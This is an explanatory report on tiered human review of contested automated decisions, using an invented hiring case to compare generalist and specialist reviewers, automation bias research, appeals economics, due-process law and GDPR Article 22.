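# Tiered human review of automated decisions: sending contested cases to specialist reviewers

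## What tiered human review is

Tiered human review is a way of handling disputed decisions that software has made or shaped. A generalist usually reviews each case first and settles the ordinary ones. The harder or more serious cases go to a specialist, such as a doctor, a hiring manager or a lawyer.

The arrangement is much older than AI. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in the US federal courts, where one judge tries a case in a district court, the loser can appeal to three circuit judges, and the nine Supreme Court justices above them mostly choose which cases they hear. Insurers let a claims handler pay or refuse straightforward claims and send disputed medical ones to a physician. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles their disagreements. Software increases the volume of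 decisions, since one program can turn away thousands of people overnight.

### Automated and contested decisions

An automated decision is one that software makes, or that a person makes by following what the software recommends. The software may learn from data or run on fixed rules a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

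Requiring a person to approve an automated recommendation does not always change the outcome much. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a program called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the program's category. Some researchers call this quasi-automation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) does not class every recommendation tool as an automated decision-maker. It advises deployers, the organisations that use such systems to make or inform decisions about people, to presume that a decision is automated when staff rely heavily on the recommendations.

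The parties sometimes disagree about who made a decision. Workday, whose recruiting software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, faces a lawsuit in California alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. In court filings of 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday points out that each customer turns on and configures the disputed features.

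A decision becomes contested when the person it affects objects and gives a reason. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, sets out idealised steps. The person learns of the decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to object, and argues for a different result. The other side may answer with a justification, and somebody settles the matter. Some people never reach the first step because they don't know software was involved.

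In Diakopoulos's example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for their income. The applicant can dispute the facts by saying the bank has the wrong figures, or argue that a fair-lending norm should override the bank's threshold. A clerk with access to payslips can settle the dispute over the figures, but the one over the threshold needs someone who knows lending rules. Disputes like the latter are much of the reason for having tiers.

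### The two tiers

The first-line reviewer looks first at a disputed or flagged decision, and is usually a generalist who takes the next case in the queue. The specialist reviewer has legal or subject knowledge that the first-line reviewer lacks, and decides escalated cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar division of work, in which an operator monitors individual outputs and a domain expert reviews borderline cases.

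When each case goes to whoever is next in the queue, the chance that an error is corrected is the average across reviewers. Suppose three recruiters share the objections equally. When the software has wrongly rejected someone, one recruiter notices 80 percent of the time, another 50 percent and the third 20 percent. (The figures are invented.) Before a recruiter is assigned, a wrongly rejected applicant has a (80 + 50 + 20) / 3 = 50 percent chance of getting the error corrected. Afterward, the chance is 80, 50 or 20 percent, depending on which recruiter got the case, and nothing about the case influenced that assignment.

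A specialist has different expertise from the three recruiters. An employment lawyer, for example, may be worse than all of them at reading a warehouse résumé but far better at spotting that the employer has held an illness against an applicant.

This report uses an invented distribution company as its running example. The company's software scores each résumé against the job posting and sends a rejection to everyone below a cut-off, without anyone reading their résumés first. Employers' own accounts suggest that this is unusual. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

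An applicant who objects to an automated decision first reaches a recruiter, the first-line reviewer, who handles routine objections such as a misread date or a missing attachment. A hiring manager takes disputes about fitness for the job, and an employment lawyer takes disputes about discrimination or legal entitlement. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) describes a real complaint from a man who says that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him.

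### Referral, appeal, second opinion and audit

Escalation is any movement of a case to a higher tier. It is called a referral if the system, a rule or the first-line reviewer starts it, as when the recruiter reads that an applicant left a job because of surgery and passes the file to the lawyer. It is called an appeal if the affected person starts it, as when the recruiter decides against an applicant, who then asks for the hiring manager. If software alone made the decision, the software counts as the lowest tier, so the objection that brings in the first human is also an appeal.

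A second opinion is another reviewer's judgment of the same case, and that reviewer need not be more senior. Two radiologists give independent opinions when they read the same scan without seeing each other's conclusions, which keeps the first judgment from influencing the second. The EDPS treats this as the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision and confirms or challenges it.

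In a quality audit, someone examines a sample of decisions to learn how well the process works. For example, a senior recruiter might reread fifty of last month's rejections. The recruiter may reverse one of them, but the audit does nothing directly for applicants outside the sample.

An audit is therefore a poor substitute for an appeal, as a small test in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) illustrates. Software decided eleven appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. In six of them, a human had to review the decision before it took effect. The other five decisions took effect without that step and went into a queue from which reviewers would sample 10 percent. Two of those five upheld the insurer's refusal, so a patient in that position would have lost the appeal, most likely without a human ever looking at the file. Both refusals were correct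 in the test, but if one had been wrong, the sample would probably have missed it.

Random samples are also an inefficient way to find the people a system has harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that ranks hiring decisions by an estimate of how strongly bias affected each one. The top 5 percent of the ranking contained 55 percent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 percent in a random selection of the same size. A deployer could use such a ranking as a referral rule, but would still want a random sample to estimate how often errors occur across all decisions, including those the ranking misses.

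### Three layouts

In a ladder, a generalist reviews every case first, and only some cases go on to a higher tier. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied a ladder at a large e-commerce platform, where sellers appeal against restrictions. A first-tier "Maker" screens each appeal, and a second-tier "Checker" re-examines the ones the Maker rejects.

Checkers often overturned a Maker's rejection because they had consulted a supplier database, validated an invoice or compared transaction logs, not because they reasoned better. An experiment with software that predicts the Checker's verdict fits this explanation. A language model on its own agreed with the human experts in 70.8 percent of cases. When the researchers made it track which checks the reviewers had carried out, and let it request more information where checks were missing, agreement rose to 87.5 percent. The upper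 tier's judgment may seem better partly because it has access to more records, and a deployer could give the lower tier some of that access.

Direct routing skips the generalist and assigns each case to a reviewer by the kind of dispute. US patent appeals, for example, go to a single specialised court whose judges, Cohen and colleagues note, tend to have more scientific background and patent experience than "the average Circuit Court judge". The distribution company could add a tick-box to its objection form that sends every claim of discrimination straight to the lawyer. However, somebody has to classify the dispute before anyone has studied it, and the applicant filling in the form may not know which kind it is.

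In the third layout, no human reviews a decision until someone appeals it. Cohen and colleagues propose this arrangement for many medical uses of AI. The software's decision stands by default, so a mistake that nobody challenges stays in place.

Real systems mix these. The distribution company uses the third layout for the rejection itself and a ladder for whatever follows.

### One applicant's case

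Suppose Ruth applies for a job as a shift manager. The job requires five years of experience running a team. Ruth ran one for eight years under the title of floor coordinator, then spent fourteen months out of work. Overnight, she receives a rejection that lists insufficient experience as the reason.

Ruth objects that she has eight years. The recruiter opens the original file and finds that the software misread a date in a two-column layout and counted three. The recruiter corrects the date and runs the score again. The score rises but still falls short, because the software doesn't count a coordinator as a manager. The recruiter doesn't know whether it should, and refers the file to the hiring manager. The hiring manager has worked with floor coordinators, knows that they set the rota and handle discipline, and accepts all eight years.

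Meanwhile Ruth has asked whether the gap lowered her score. The recruiter replies that gaps count against everybody. Ruth appeals, explaining that the gap was for cancer treatment, and the case goes to the employment lawyer. The lawyer needs to know how the software weighs a gap and whether the employer may lawfully hold this one against her, and neither answer is in the résumé. The lawyer learns from the vendor that the gap lowered Ruth's score, tells the recruiter to disregard it, and Ruth gets her interview. The lawyer also asks for an audit of other rejections in which a gap made the difference, because those applicants never objected.

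Under direct routing, Ruth's complaint about the gap would have gone straight to the lawyer if she had thought to mention the illness. Her complaint about the date would have wasted a specialist's time.

### Wrongful confirmation, wrongful reversal and automation bias

If the recruiter had glanced at Ruth's score and left the rejection in place, the review would have been a wrongful confirmation, which is a review that leaves a wrong decision standing. A wrongful reversal is a review that overturns a correct decision, as when a hiring manager approves a rejected applicant who lacks a licence the job requires.

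A system can avoid one of these errors and still make the other. In live use, the system that Du and colleagues built had 100 percent precision on approvals, which means the Checker agreed whenever the system recommended reinstating a seller. That figure covers only wrongful reversals, and a system could reach it by approving hardly anyone and leaving many honest sellers shut out. Overall agreement of 96.3 percent makes that unlikely here, but both figures treat the Checker's verdict as correct, so mistakes by the Checker don't show up in either one.

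Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It is an especially important cause of wrongful confirmation when people review software. In the classic demonstration, Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots in a simulated engine fire an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75 percent of the pilots followed it, compared with 25 percent who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

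*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that experiment and distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a recruiter never opens the résumé that contradicts the score, while in the strong form, the recruiter opens it, sees the eight years, and still sides with the score.

On their account, automation bias requires that the person had access to contradicting evidence. A recruiter who can see only a score, and wrongly confirms it, has not shown automation bias, because there was nothing to check the score against. They also exclude errors by people whose workload leaves no reasonable time for checking. The distinction matters because training recruiters to be sceptical will not give them a missing résumé or extend a two-minute time limit.

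Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a tiered system, an error of omission can be a failure to refer a case. The review also suggests that explanations may not fix the problem, because both overly technical and overly simple ones can reinforce misplaced trust.

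Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the figures don't transfer directly to a clinic, but they are a reason not to assume that a specialist who sees the software's answer first will be immune to it.

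The closest evidence for Ruth's situation comes from *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). They asked 528 people in the United States to pick three of five candidates for a job, with four minutes to read the résumés. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two of another race, and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. For high-status jobs, participants chose a White majority about 49 percent of the time when they saw no recommendations. That rose to 75 percent when simulated AI recommendations moderately favoured White candidates and to 90 percent when they favoured only White candidates. Recommendations favouring the non-White candidates lowered it to 25 and 9 percent.

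The participants were recruited online and were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no significant difference. They were also making a first selection, whereas Ruth's recruiter is answering an objection that points to a specific error, which should make the error easier to see. The experiment also implies that case-by-case review can miss bias. The four candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice was plainly a mistake. The bias showed only in the pattern across many choices, which a reviewer looking at one file cannot see.

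People also sometimes trust algorithms too little. After watching an algorithm make mistakes, some discount its advice even where it outperforms human judgment, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. A hiring manager who has just seen the software misread Ruth's dates may distrust its next ten rejections, including the correct ones, which can lead to wrongful reversals.

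## Deciding whether a specialist tier is worth its cost

An employment lawyer's time costs several times as much as a recruiter's, and a deployer pays for it mainly to reduce wrong decisions. Whether the price is reasonable depends on how many errors the lawyer catches that the recruiter would have missed, how much harm those errors would do, and what else the money could buy, such as a repair to the software.

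Four arguments for paying for a specialist tier come from economics, court procedure, constitutional law and medical AI. They don't all support the same design, and one supports keeping people out of the initial decision altogether.

### Saving specialists for hard cases

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why organisations arrange expertise in tiers. Expertise is expensive to acquire, so it is worth acquiring only if the expert uses it often. Most objections to a hiring decision are about ordinary problems, such as a misread date. A company that made every reviewer a lawyer would be paying for legal knowledge that went unused most of the day. It does better if recruiters learn the common problems and a few specialists learn the rare ones.

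Garicano's argument for a hierarchy applies when it is hard to match each problem with the person who can solve it. The recruiter then tries every case and passes the ones that are too hard to the lawyer. If anyone could easily tell which problems were rare, the company could send them straight to the lawyer and wouldn't need a hierarchy.

All this relies on workers noticing when a problem is beyond them. A mechanic who fails to fix an engine finds out when it doesn't start, but a recruiter who wrongly confirms Ruth's rejection gets no such signal and closes the file. The usual answer is to add triggers that don't depend on the recruiter's doubts. A rule can also refer every file that mentions an illness, and Ruth can appeal. How much the company gains from its specialists then depends heavily on which cases those triggers pick out.

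### A worked comparison

Suppose 1,000 applicants contest their rejections, and the software got 200 of them wrong. (All figures here are invented.) A generalist's review costs 10 per case, corrects 60 percent of wrong rejections and wrongly reverses 5 percent of correct ones. A specialist's review costs 100 per case, corrects 90 percent and wrongly reverses 2 percent.

Using only generalists costs 10,000. They miss 80 of the 200 wrong rejections and wrongly reverse 40 of the 800 correct ones, which leaves 120 errors. Using only specialists costs 100,000. They miss 20 and wrongly reverse 16, which leaves 36 errors.

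In the ladder, generalists review all 1,000 cases and refer 250 to specialists, including 120 that the software wrongly rejected. The generalists cost 10,000 and the specialists cost 25,000. The specialists miss 12 of the 120 wrong rejections and wrongly reverse 2.6 of the other 130. The generalists decide the remaining 750 cases, where they miss 32 of 80 wrong rejections and wrongly reverse 33.5 of 670 correct ones. The total is 12 + 2.6 + 32 + 33.5 = 80.1 errors.

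| Design | Cost | Wrongful confirmations | Wrongful reversals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalists alone | 10,000 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Ladder, 250 cases referred at random | 35,000 | 65 | 34 | 99 |
| Ladder, 250 cases including 120 wrong rejections | 35,000 | 44 | about 36 | about 80 |
| Specialists alone | 100,000 | 20 | 16 | 36 |

Moving from generalists alone to the ladder with 120 wrong rejections costs an extra 25,000 and avoids 39.9 errors, or about 627 per error avoided. Moving from that ladder to specialists alone costs another 65,000 and avoids another 44.1 errors, or about 1,474 per error avoided. A deployer that puts the harm of an average error below 627 should use generalists alone. Between 627 and 1,474, the ladder is the best of these designs, and above 1,474, specialists alone are.

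Comparing specialists directly with generalists gives an extra cost of 90,000 / 84, or about 1,071 per error avoided. This figure doesn't show that the ladder achieves nearly half the improvement for 28 percent of the extra money.

Random referral does much worse because it sends specialists only 50 wrong rejections. It avoids 21 errors at a cost of about 1,190 each. The deployer could get the same result for 32,500 by sending 250 random cases straight to specialists, which avoids paying a generalist to review cases that a specialist then decides.

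Selection matters so much because a specialist's advantage is concentrated in the wrong rejections. Referring a wrong rejection to a specialist avoids 0.3 errors on average (0.9 − 0.6), while referring a correct one avoids only 0.03 (0.05 − 0.02). The rule for referring a single case also starts from 0.3 and 0.03.

### What the comparison assumes

The example's most important assumption is that generalists are as accurate on the cases they keep as they would have been on the whole batch. They probably won't be, so the error count could be higher or lower.

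Without specialists, the generalists would correct 120 of the 200 wrong rejections. If they are good at recognising what they don't understand, they might have corrected only 48 of the 120 they refer. The other 72 they would correct are then among the 80 they keep, so they miss 8 of those 80 instead of 32. Total errors fall to about 56, and each error avoided costs about 391.

If they refer whatever looks most obviously wrong, 96 of those 120 errors are ones they would have corrected themselves. So they correct only 24 of the 80 they keep and miss 56. About 104 errors remain, which is worse than random referral, and each error avoided costs about 1,572.

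To judge its specialist tier, a deployer needs to know how many of the referred wrong rejections a generalist would have missed. The error rate among referred cases doesn't measure this, because the referred batch contains 120 wrong rejections in both versions.

The example also counts both kinds of error equally, although wrongly rejecting Ruth may deprive her of a job and interviewing an unqualified applicant may take only an hour of the company's time. It prices referred cases at the specialist average, although they are likely to take longer. If they took twice as long, the ladder would cost 60,000 and each error avoided would cost about 1,253. The example also assumes that specialists are much more accurate than generalists, but the real difference varies by field and needs separate evidence.

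### Using what the affected person knows

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains how a court system can find the cases worth a second look without searching for them. The losing side often has information about whether the court made a mistake. If people with a real grievance are more likely to appeal, the higher court spends its time mainly on decisions that need correcting. Making the lower court more careful would add costs in every case. This is also why the loser, not the higher court, has the right to start an appeal. Ruth, for example, already knows that she ran a team for eight years, while the company would have to pay someone to find out.

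Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) shows that people appeal if and only if the decision was wrong when Rc > c > Rn. Here Rc is a person's expected gain from appealing a wrong decision, Rn is the expected gain from appealing a right one, and c is the cost of appealing.

As an invented example, suppose an interview is worth 500 to an applicant, and the specialist reverses 90 percent of wrong rejections and 2 percent of correct ones. Then Rc is 450 and Rn is 10. If appealing costs an amount between these, in time or money, only wrongly rejected applicants appeal. If it costs almost nothing, everyone appeals, and a fee of 20 would deter those who were correctly rejected. If it costs 600, nobody appeals, and a subsidy of 200 would bring back those who were wrongly rejected.

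Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, argued that this sorting would undo itself. If only wronged people appeal, a judge who realises it can reverse every decision without reading the file. People with hopeless cases then have a reason to appeal too, so an appeal no longer indicates that the original decision was wrong.

Shavell proposed a procedural rule against treating the appeal as evidence. Schwartz answered that a rational judge would have no reason to obey the rule once the case arrived. Shavell replied that civil procedure teachers he had asked thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps reversible error, for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason. In a company, requiring the specialist to give a reason from the file would have much of the same effect.

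Schwartz also thought Shavell overestimated what appeals add. In Shavell's model, people choose whether to appeal, but the set of cases reaching the lower court is fixed. The model therefore omits one way to improve the lower court, which is to change who brings cases there. For example, a recruiter known for careful reviews might attract fewer hopeless objections.

A higher tier may prevent some errors in cases that never reach it. Shavell's *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives* examines how the threat of an appeal can lead adjudicators to decide correctly in the first place. The threat has to be credible, so society must spend something on appeal courts even if few people use them. When adjudicators are unsure whether the loser will appeal, the threat works less well, appeals occur, and the process may no longer be worth its cost. In hiring, this incentive can influence a recruiter who hears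 about reversals, but it affects the software that made the original decision only if someone at the company or the vendor acts on them.

Some errors also matter more to other people than to the person who could appeal. Shavell (2010) gives the example of a reversal that would create new law that doesn't matter to the appellant. If Ruth had found another job before the recruiter replied, she would have had little reason to pursue the question about her employment gap, even though the same weighting was lowering other applicants' scores.

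### Matching the procedure to the stakes

The threshold of 627 can't be applied until someone decides how much harm an error does. US constitutional law has a well-known method for weighing harm against cost, which comes from a case about disability benefits.

George Eldridge had received those benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded, largely from medical reports, that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He had a right to a hearing, but only after the cut-off, and people in his position waited more than a year for a decision. He sued, arguing that the hearing should come before the payments ended.

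In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Powell wrote for the Supreme Court that the procedure a person is due depends on three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much an added safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Read as arithmetic, the test favours a safeguard when the harm of an error, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of one, exceeds the cost. In the worked example, the ladder reduces the chance of an error by about 4 percentage points for an extra 25 per case, so it passes the test if an average error does more than 627 of harm.

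The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that anyone who eventually won would receive back pay. Because the decisions turned mostly on medical reports, it thought an oral hearing would add little. It also warned that money spent protecting people who don't qualify may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

The parties disagreed even about how common errors were. Their figures for how often claimants won a reversal ran from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of appealed reconsiderations. The Court considered neither decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, and a reversal based on new evidence doesn't show that the original decision was careless. A deployer will have the same trouble interpreting its own overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the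 reviewer changes.

Powell wrote that the risk of error should be judged by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the claim of limited hardship speculative and pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, which left the parents and children sleeping in one bed. Tiered review is partly a response to this conflict, because it can give a rare, severe case a procedure that the average case wouldn't justify, provided somebody recognises the case as severe.

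In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw raised a more basic objection to the test, which is that the Court concentrated on technique and neglected the values behind due process. For instance, people might want a hearing because it treats them with respect, as well as because it produces fewer mistakes.

There is some evidence that job applicants value an appeal for more than correcting mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose repeatedly between two imaginary hiring systems. Offering human re-review after a rejection made them 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system. If applicants wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, this effect should have grown as the share of qualified people wrongly rejected rose from 10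 to 30 percent. It hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out a shift of more than 3 points either way.

The appeals in the experiment were free for applicants, and the descriptions didn't mention how well the appeals worked. Some participants may have doubted that an employer that made so many errors would run a good appeal process. Still, the result suggests that a deployer who counts only corrected errors will undervalue the right to appeal. It is weaker evidence about the value of specialists, because participants were told that a human would look at the decision again but not what that human knew.

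The balance can also change over time. *Adaptable Due Process* says that courts may have to reweigh the *Mathews* factors because of automated benefit cut-offs that recipients struggle to challenge and cuts in legal aid. The constitutional test doesn't bind private employers, but they face a similar calculation. They also have a reason to give errors too little weight, because they pay for the lawyer while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful rejection.

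### Bringing people in only on appeal

Having humans review decisions only after someone appeals saves the most money at the start of the process. Cohen and colleagues, who propose this design, give several reasons besides cost. People who appeal may reveal relevant facts that the developers did not include in the model. Appeals also give people a voice, which may make them more willing to trust the system, and leave moral questions to a human.

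Their example of a missing fact involves kidney transplants. An algorithm may sensibly consider the distance between donor and recipient, but a human reviewer might justify an exception for Hawaii because it is so far from the mainland. Psychologists call such a fact a "broken-leg cue", after Paul Meehl's example in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies, but the professor has just broken a leg. Such a cue is decisive when it occurs but too rare for a statistical model to include.

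Their least intuitive reason is that adding a human to the initial decision can make it worse. In the worked example, suppose the software rejected 20,000 applicants in all, 800 of them (4 percent) wrongly. If generalists reviewed every rejection with the same accuracy as before, they would correct 480 wrong rejections but wrongly reverse 960 correct ones. The number of errors would rise from 800 to 1,280.

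The same generalists reduce errors among the 1,000 contested cases because 20 percent of those rejections are wrong. Given their accuracy, they correct more errors than they introduce only if more than about 7.7 percent of the decisions they review are wrong. For specialists, the threshold is about 2.2 percent. Review on appeal works better here because applicants are more likely to contest wrong rejections than correct ones.

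Cohen and colleagues adapt other parts of court procedure. Where accuracy is the only issue, as in deciding whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, they suggest that the human overturn the software only for a clear error. Where the model itself may be unfair, they suggest a fresh review, in which the reviewer decides without deferring to the earlier result. A central team could hear appeals about the same software together, which would help it spot bias that doesn't show in a single file. Cohen and colleagues cite a hospital algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so recommended too little care for Black patients.

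To keep appeals from overwhelming reviewers, Cohen and colleagues consider fees, penalties for frivolous appeals, and discretion to refuse cases, which the US Supreme Court has. Shavell also favours making discretionary review available. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that little direct evidence compares different ways of involving humans, so their proposal rests mainly on the analogy with courts and on research about human judgment.

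### People who don't appeal

Of the 800 people the software wrongly rejected in the larger example, only 200 objected. Even a perfect specialist would leave the other 600 rejections in place, which is the main objection to relying on appeals. As Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it.

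Health insurance is a large real example. Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* (2026) cites an analysis of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans in which patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims, although insurers often reverse denials on appeal. The people who appeal are not a random selection either. Michal Horný and Alex Hoagland studied 51,299 claims that private insurers denied between 2017 and 2019 (Medical Economics, 2025). Patients with household incomes below $50,000 were the least likely to have a denial contested and the least likely to have one reversed (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2025).

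If poorer patients contested only their strongest claims, they should win more often than richer patients, but they win less often. UMass Amherst notes that patients' healthcare providers can also challenge a denial, so part of the difference may come from who had a provider willing and able to do so.

Cohen and colleagues suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, and a payment for people who appeal and win. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to tell people without lawyers about deadlines, procedural steps and the evidence that would strengthen their case. It calls this a partial remedy. The agency could tune the explanations to discourage appeals, and it is hard to separate information from legal advice.

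If AI can draft an appeal in a minute, it lowers the cost of appealing for people with hopeless cases as well as good ones. Under Shavell's condition, once that cost falls below Rn, everyone has a reason to appeal, and the decision to appeal no longer helps reviewers separate good cases from hopeless ones. A fee would restore this sorting but would also deter poor applicants with good cases. A deployer can avoid part of this problem by also referring some cases whether or not the applicant appeals, as in the lawyer's audit of other rejections in which an employment gap made the difference.

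### Review as cover for a flawed system

Green's larger objection is that human review can make a bad system look acceptable. He surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while most evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges often detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release.

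If that is right, a policy that permits an algorithm on condition of human oversight gives officials both false confidence and someone to blame. Green describes a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after an incorrect facial-recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation but also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

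A reviewer's final say may mean little in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers Avola, a decision-support tool whose public register entry stresses that caseworkers make the decisions about benefits. A staff member points out in the paper that the entry can't show the conditions caseworkers work under. If they are short of time, or have to write a report justifying any departure from Avola's recommendation for quality-assurance staff to check, it would be easier for them to agree with it.

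Ruth's misread date shows how a specialist tier could become an excuse for not repairing the software. Suppose the fault with two-column résumés causes 30 percent of the software's 800 wrong rejections, or 240, and the same share of the wrong rejections that applicants contest. Applicants would contest 60 of the 240, and generalists would correct 36 of those. Repairing the software would prevent all 240, 204 more than the generalists would correct. If the repair cost 15,000, each additional error avoided would cost about 74, far less than the 627 for adding the ladder. A company that advertised its hiring managers' careful reviews but left the fault in place would be spending its money badly, and most of the people it harmed would never reach a hiring manager.

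Green argues that some uses of algorithms, such as police facial recognition, may be unjust even when they work accurately. Better reviewers would therefore not fully answer his criticisms. Effective review would also make such a system harder to criticise.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which moves the scrutiny to the decision to adopt the algorithm. An agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If the decision requires much individual discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it requires little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. To combine the two, the agency would need experimental evidence that doing so improves decisions, preferably from laypeople first and then from practitioners, and a plan to monitor the results. The public or a democratically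 accountable body would then have to approve the plan. Green's models include Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This critique applies more strongly to some disputes than to others. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which no reviewer can check at the time, whereas anyone can check a date on Ruth's résumé. An objection also brings information that the software didn't have, while much of the research Green cites concerns people deciding whether to accept a recommendation. Green doubts that review after the fact improves most decisions, but he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. A private employer has no city council to approve its software, but it could still adopt the first half of his proposal and test whether its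 specialists correct the software's errors before it relies on a specialist tier.

### When one good tier beats two

Sometimes the cheapest improvement is better first-line review. Suppose the company spends 25 per case instead of 10 to give recruiters more time, the original résumé and the vendor's notes on scoring. If they then correct 80 percent of wrong rejections and wrongly reverse 3 percent of correct ones, 64 errors remain at a total cost of 25,000, compared with about 80 errors for 35,000 under the tiered system.

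As Shavell points out, improving the first tier still adds a cost to every case, but here that cost is only 15 per case, or 15,000 in total, compared with 25,000 for the referrals. An improvement of this size is most plausible where specialists do better because they can see more records, as Du and colleagues found on their e-commerce platform.

Sometimes it is better to drop the generalist tier instead. In the example, sending every case to specialists is the better choice when an average error does more than 1,474 of harm. Dropping the generalists also makes sense if most cases need a specialist anyway. A ladder that refers 80 percent of its cases costs 90 per case, only 10 less than using specialists throughout, and generalists still decide the remaining fifth. Above 90 percent, the ladder costs more than specialists alone, and each referred applicant has waited for two reviews.

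A tiered system also has to select cases better than chance. With 250 referrals and the original accuracy figures, at least 59 must be wrong rejections before the system avoids errors more cheaply than having specialists review every case. That is only slightly more than the 50 expected from random referral, but the generalists who referred only the obvious errors did no better than random referral even with 120 wrong rejections among their referrals.

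The number of referrals matters too, because a specialist on a retainer costs money whether or not anyone appeals. A retainer of 20,000 a year adds 80 per case if the company refers 250 cases, and 2,000 per case if it refers ten. A small employer would do better to train its recruiter and hire a lawyer by the hour.

First-tier reviewers can learn some specialist knowledge from a single case. Once the hiring manager has accepted Ruth's years as a floor coordinator, a recruiter can count the next coordinator's experience without asking. But a recruiter still needs a lawyer to decide whether the company may hold an employment gap for cancer treatment against an applicant.

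## Establishing what the law requires of the reviewer

A deployer has to consider the law as well as cost when designing the review process. Several laws give people a right to have a human review a decision, and some specify what that reviewer must know and be free to do. Most let the deployer choose the number of tiers. The main exception is American health insurance, where regulators require a clinician with relevant expertise to review disputed medical questions.

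The laws also differ in when they give someone the right to a review. Under some, Ruth could demand one only because the software rejected her without anyone reading her résumé, while under others she could do so even if a recruiter had made the final choice after looking at her score.

### Europe's right to human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

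The article doesn't describe the human who intervenes. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities wrote that a reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". They also expect the reviewer to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the affected person has added.

Neither the article nor the guidelines require or forbid a specialist tier, but whether a reviewer is capable depends on the dispute. Ruth's recruiter could correct the date but could not settle the legal question about her employment gap, so a review that ended with the recruiter would probably not have met the standard on that question. The company could meet it by sending the question to the lawyer, either directly or through the recruiter.

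If a person genuinely took part in the original decision, it was not solely automated, and Ruth has no right to intervention under Article 22(3). That gives employers a reason to put a recruiter between the software and the applicant. The authorities anticipated this and warned that a "token gesture" of human oversight doesn't count.

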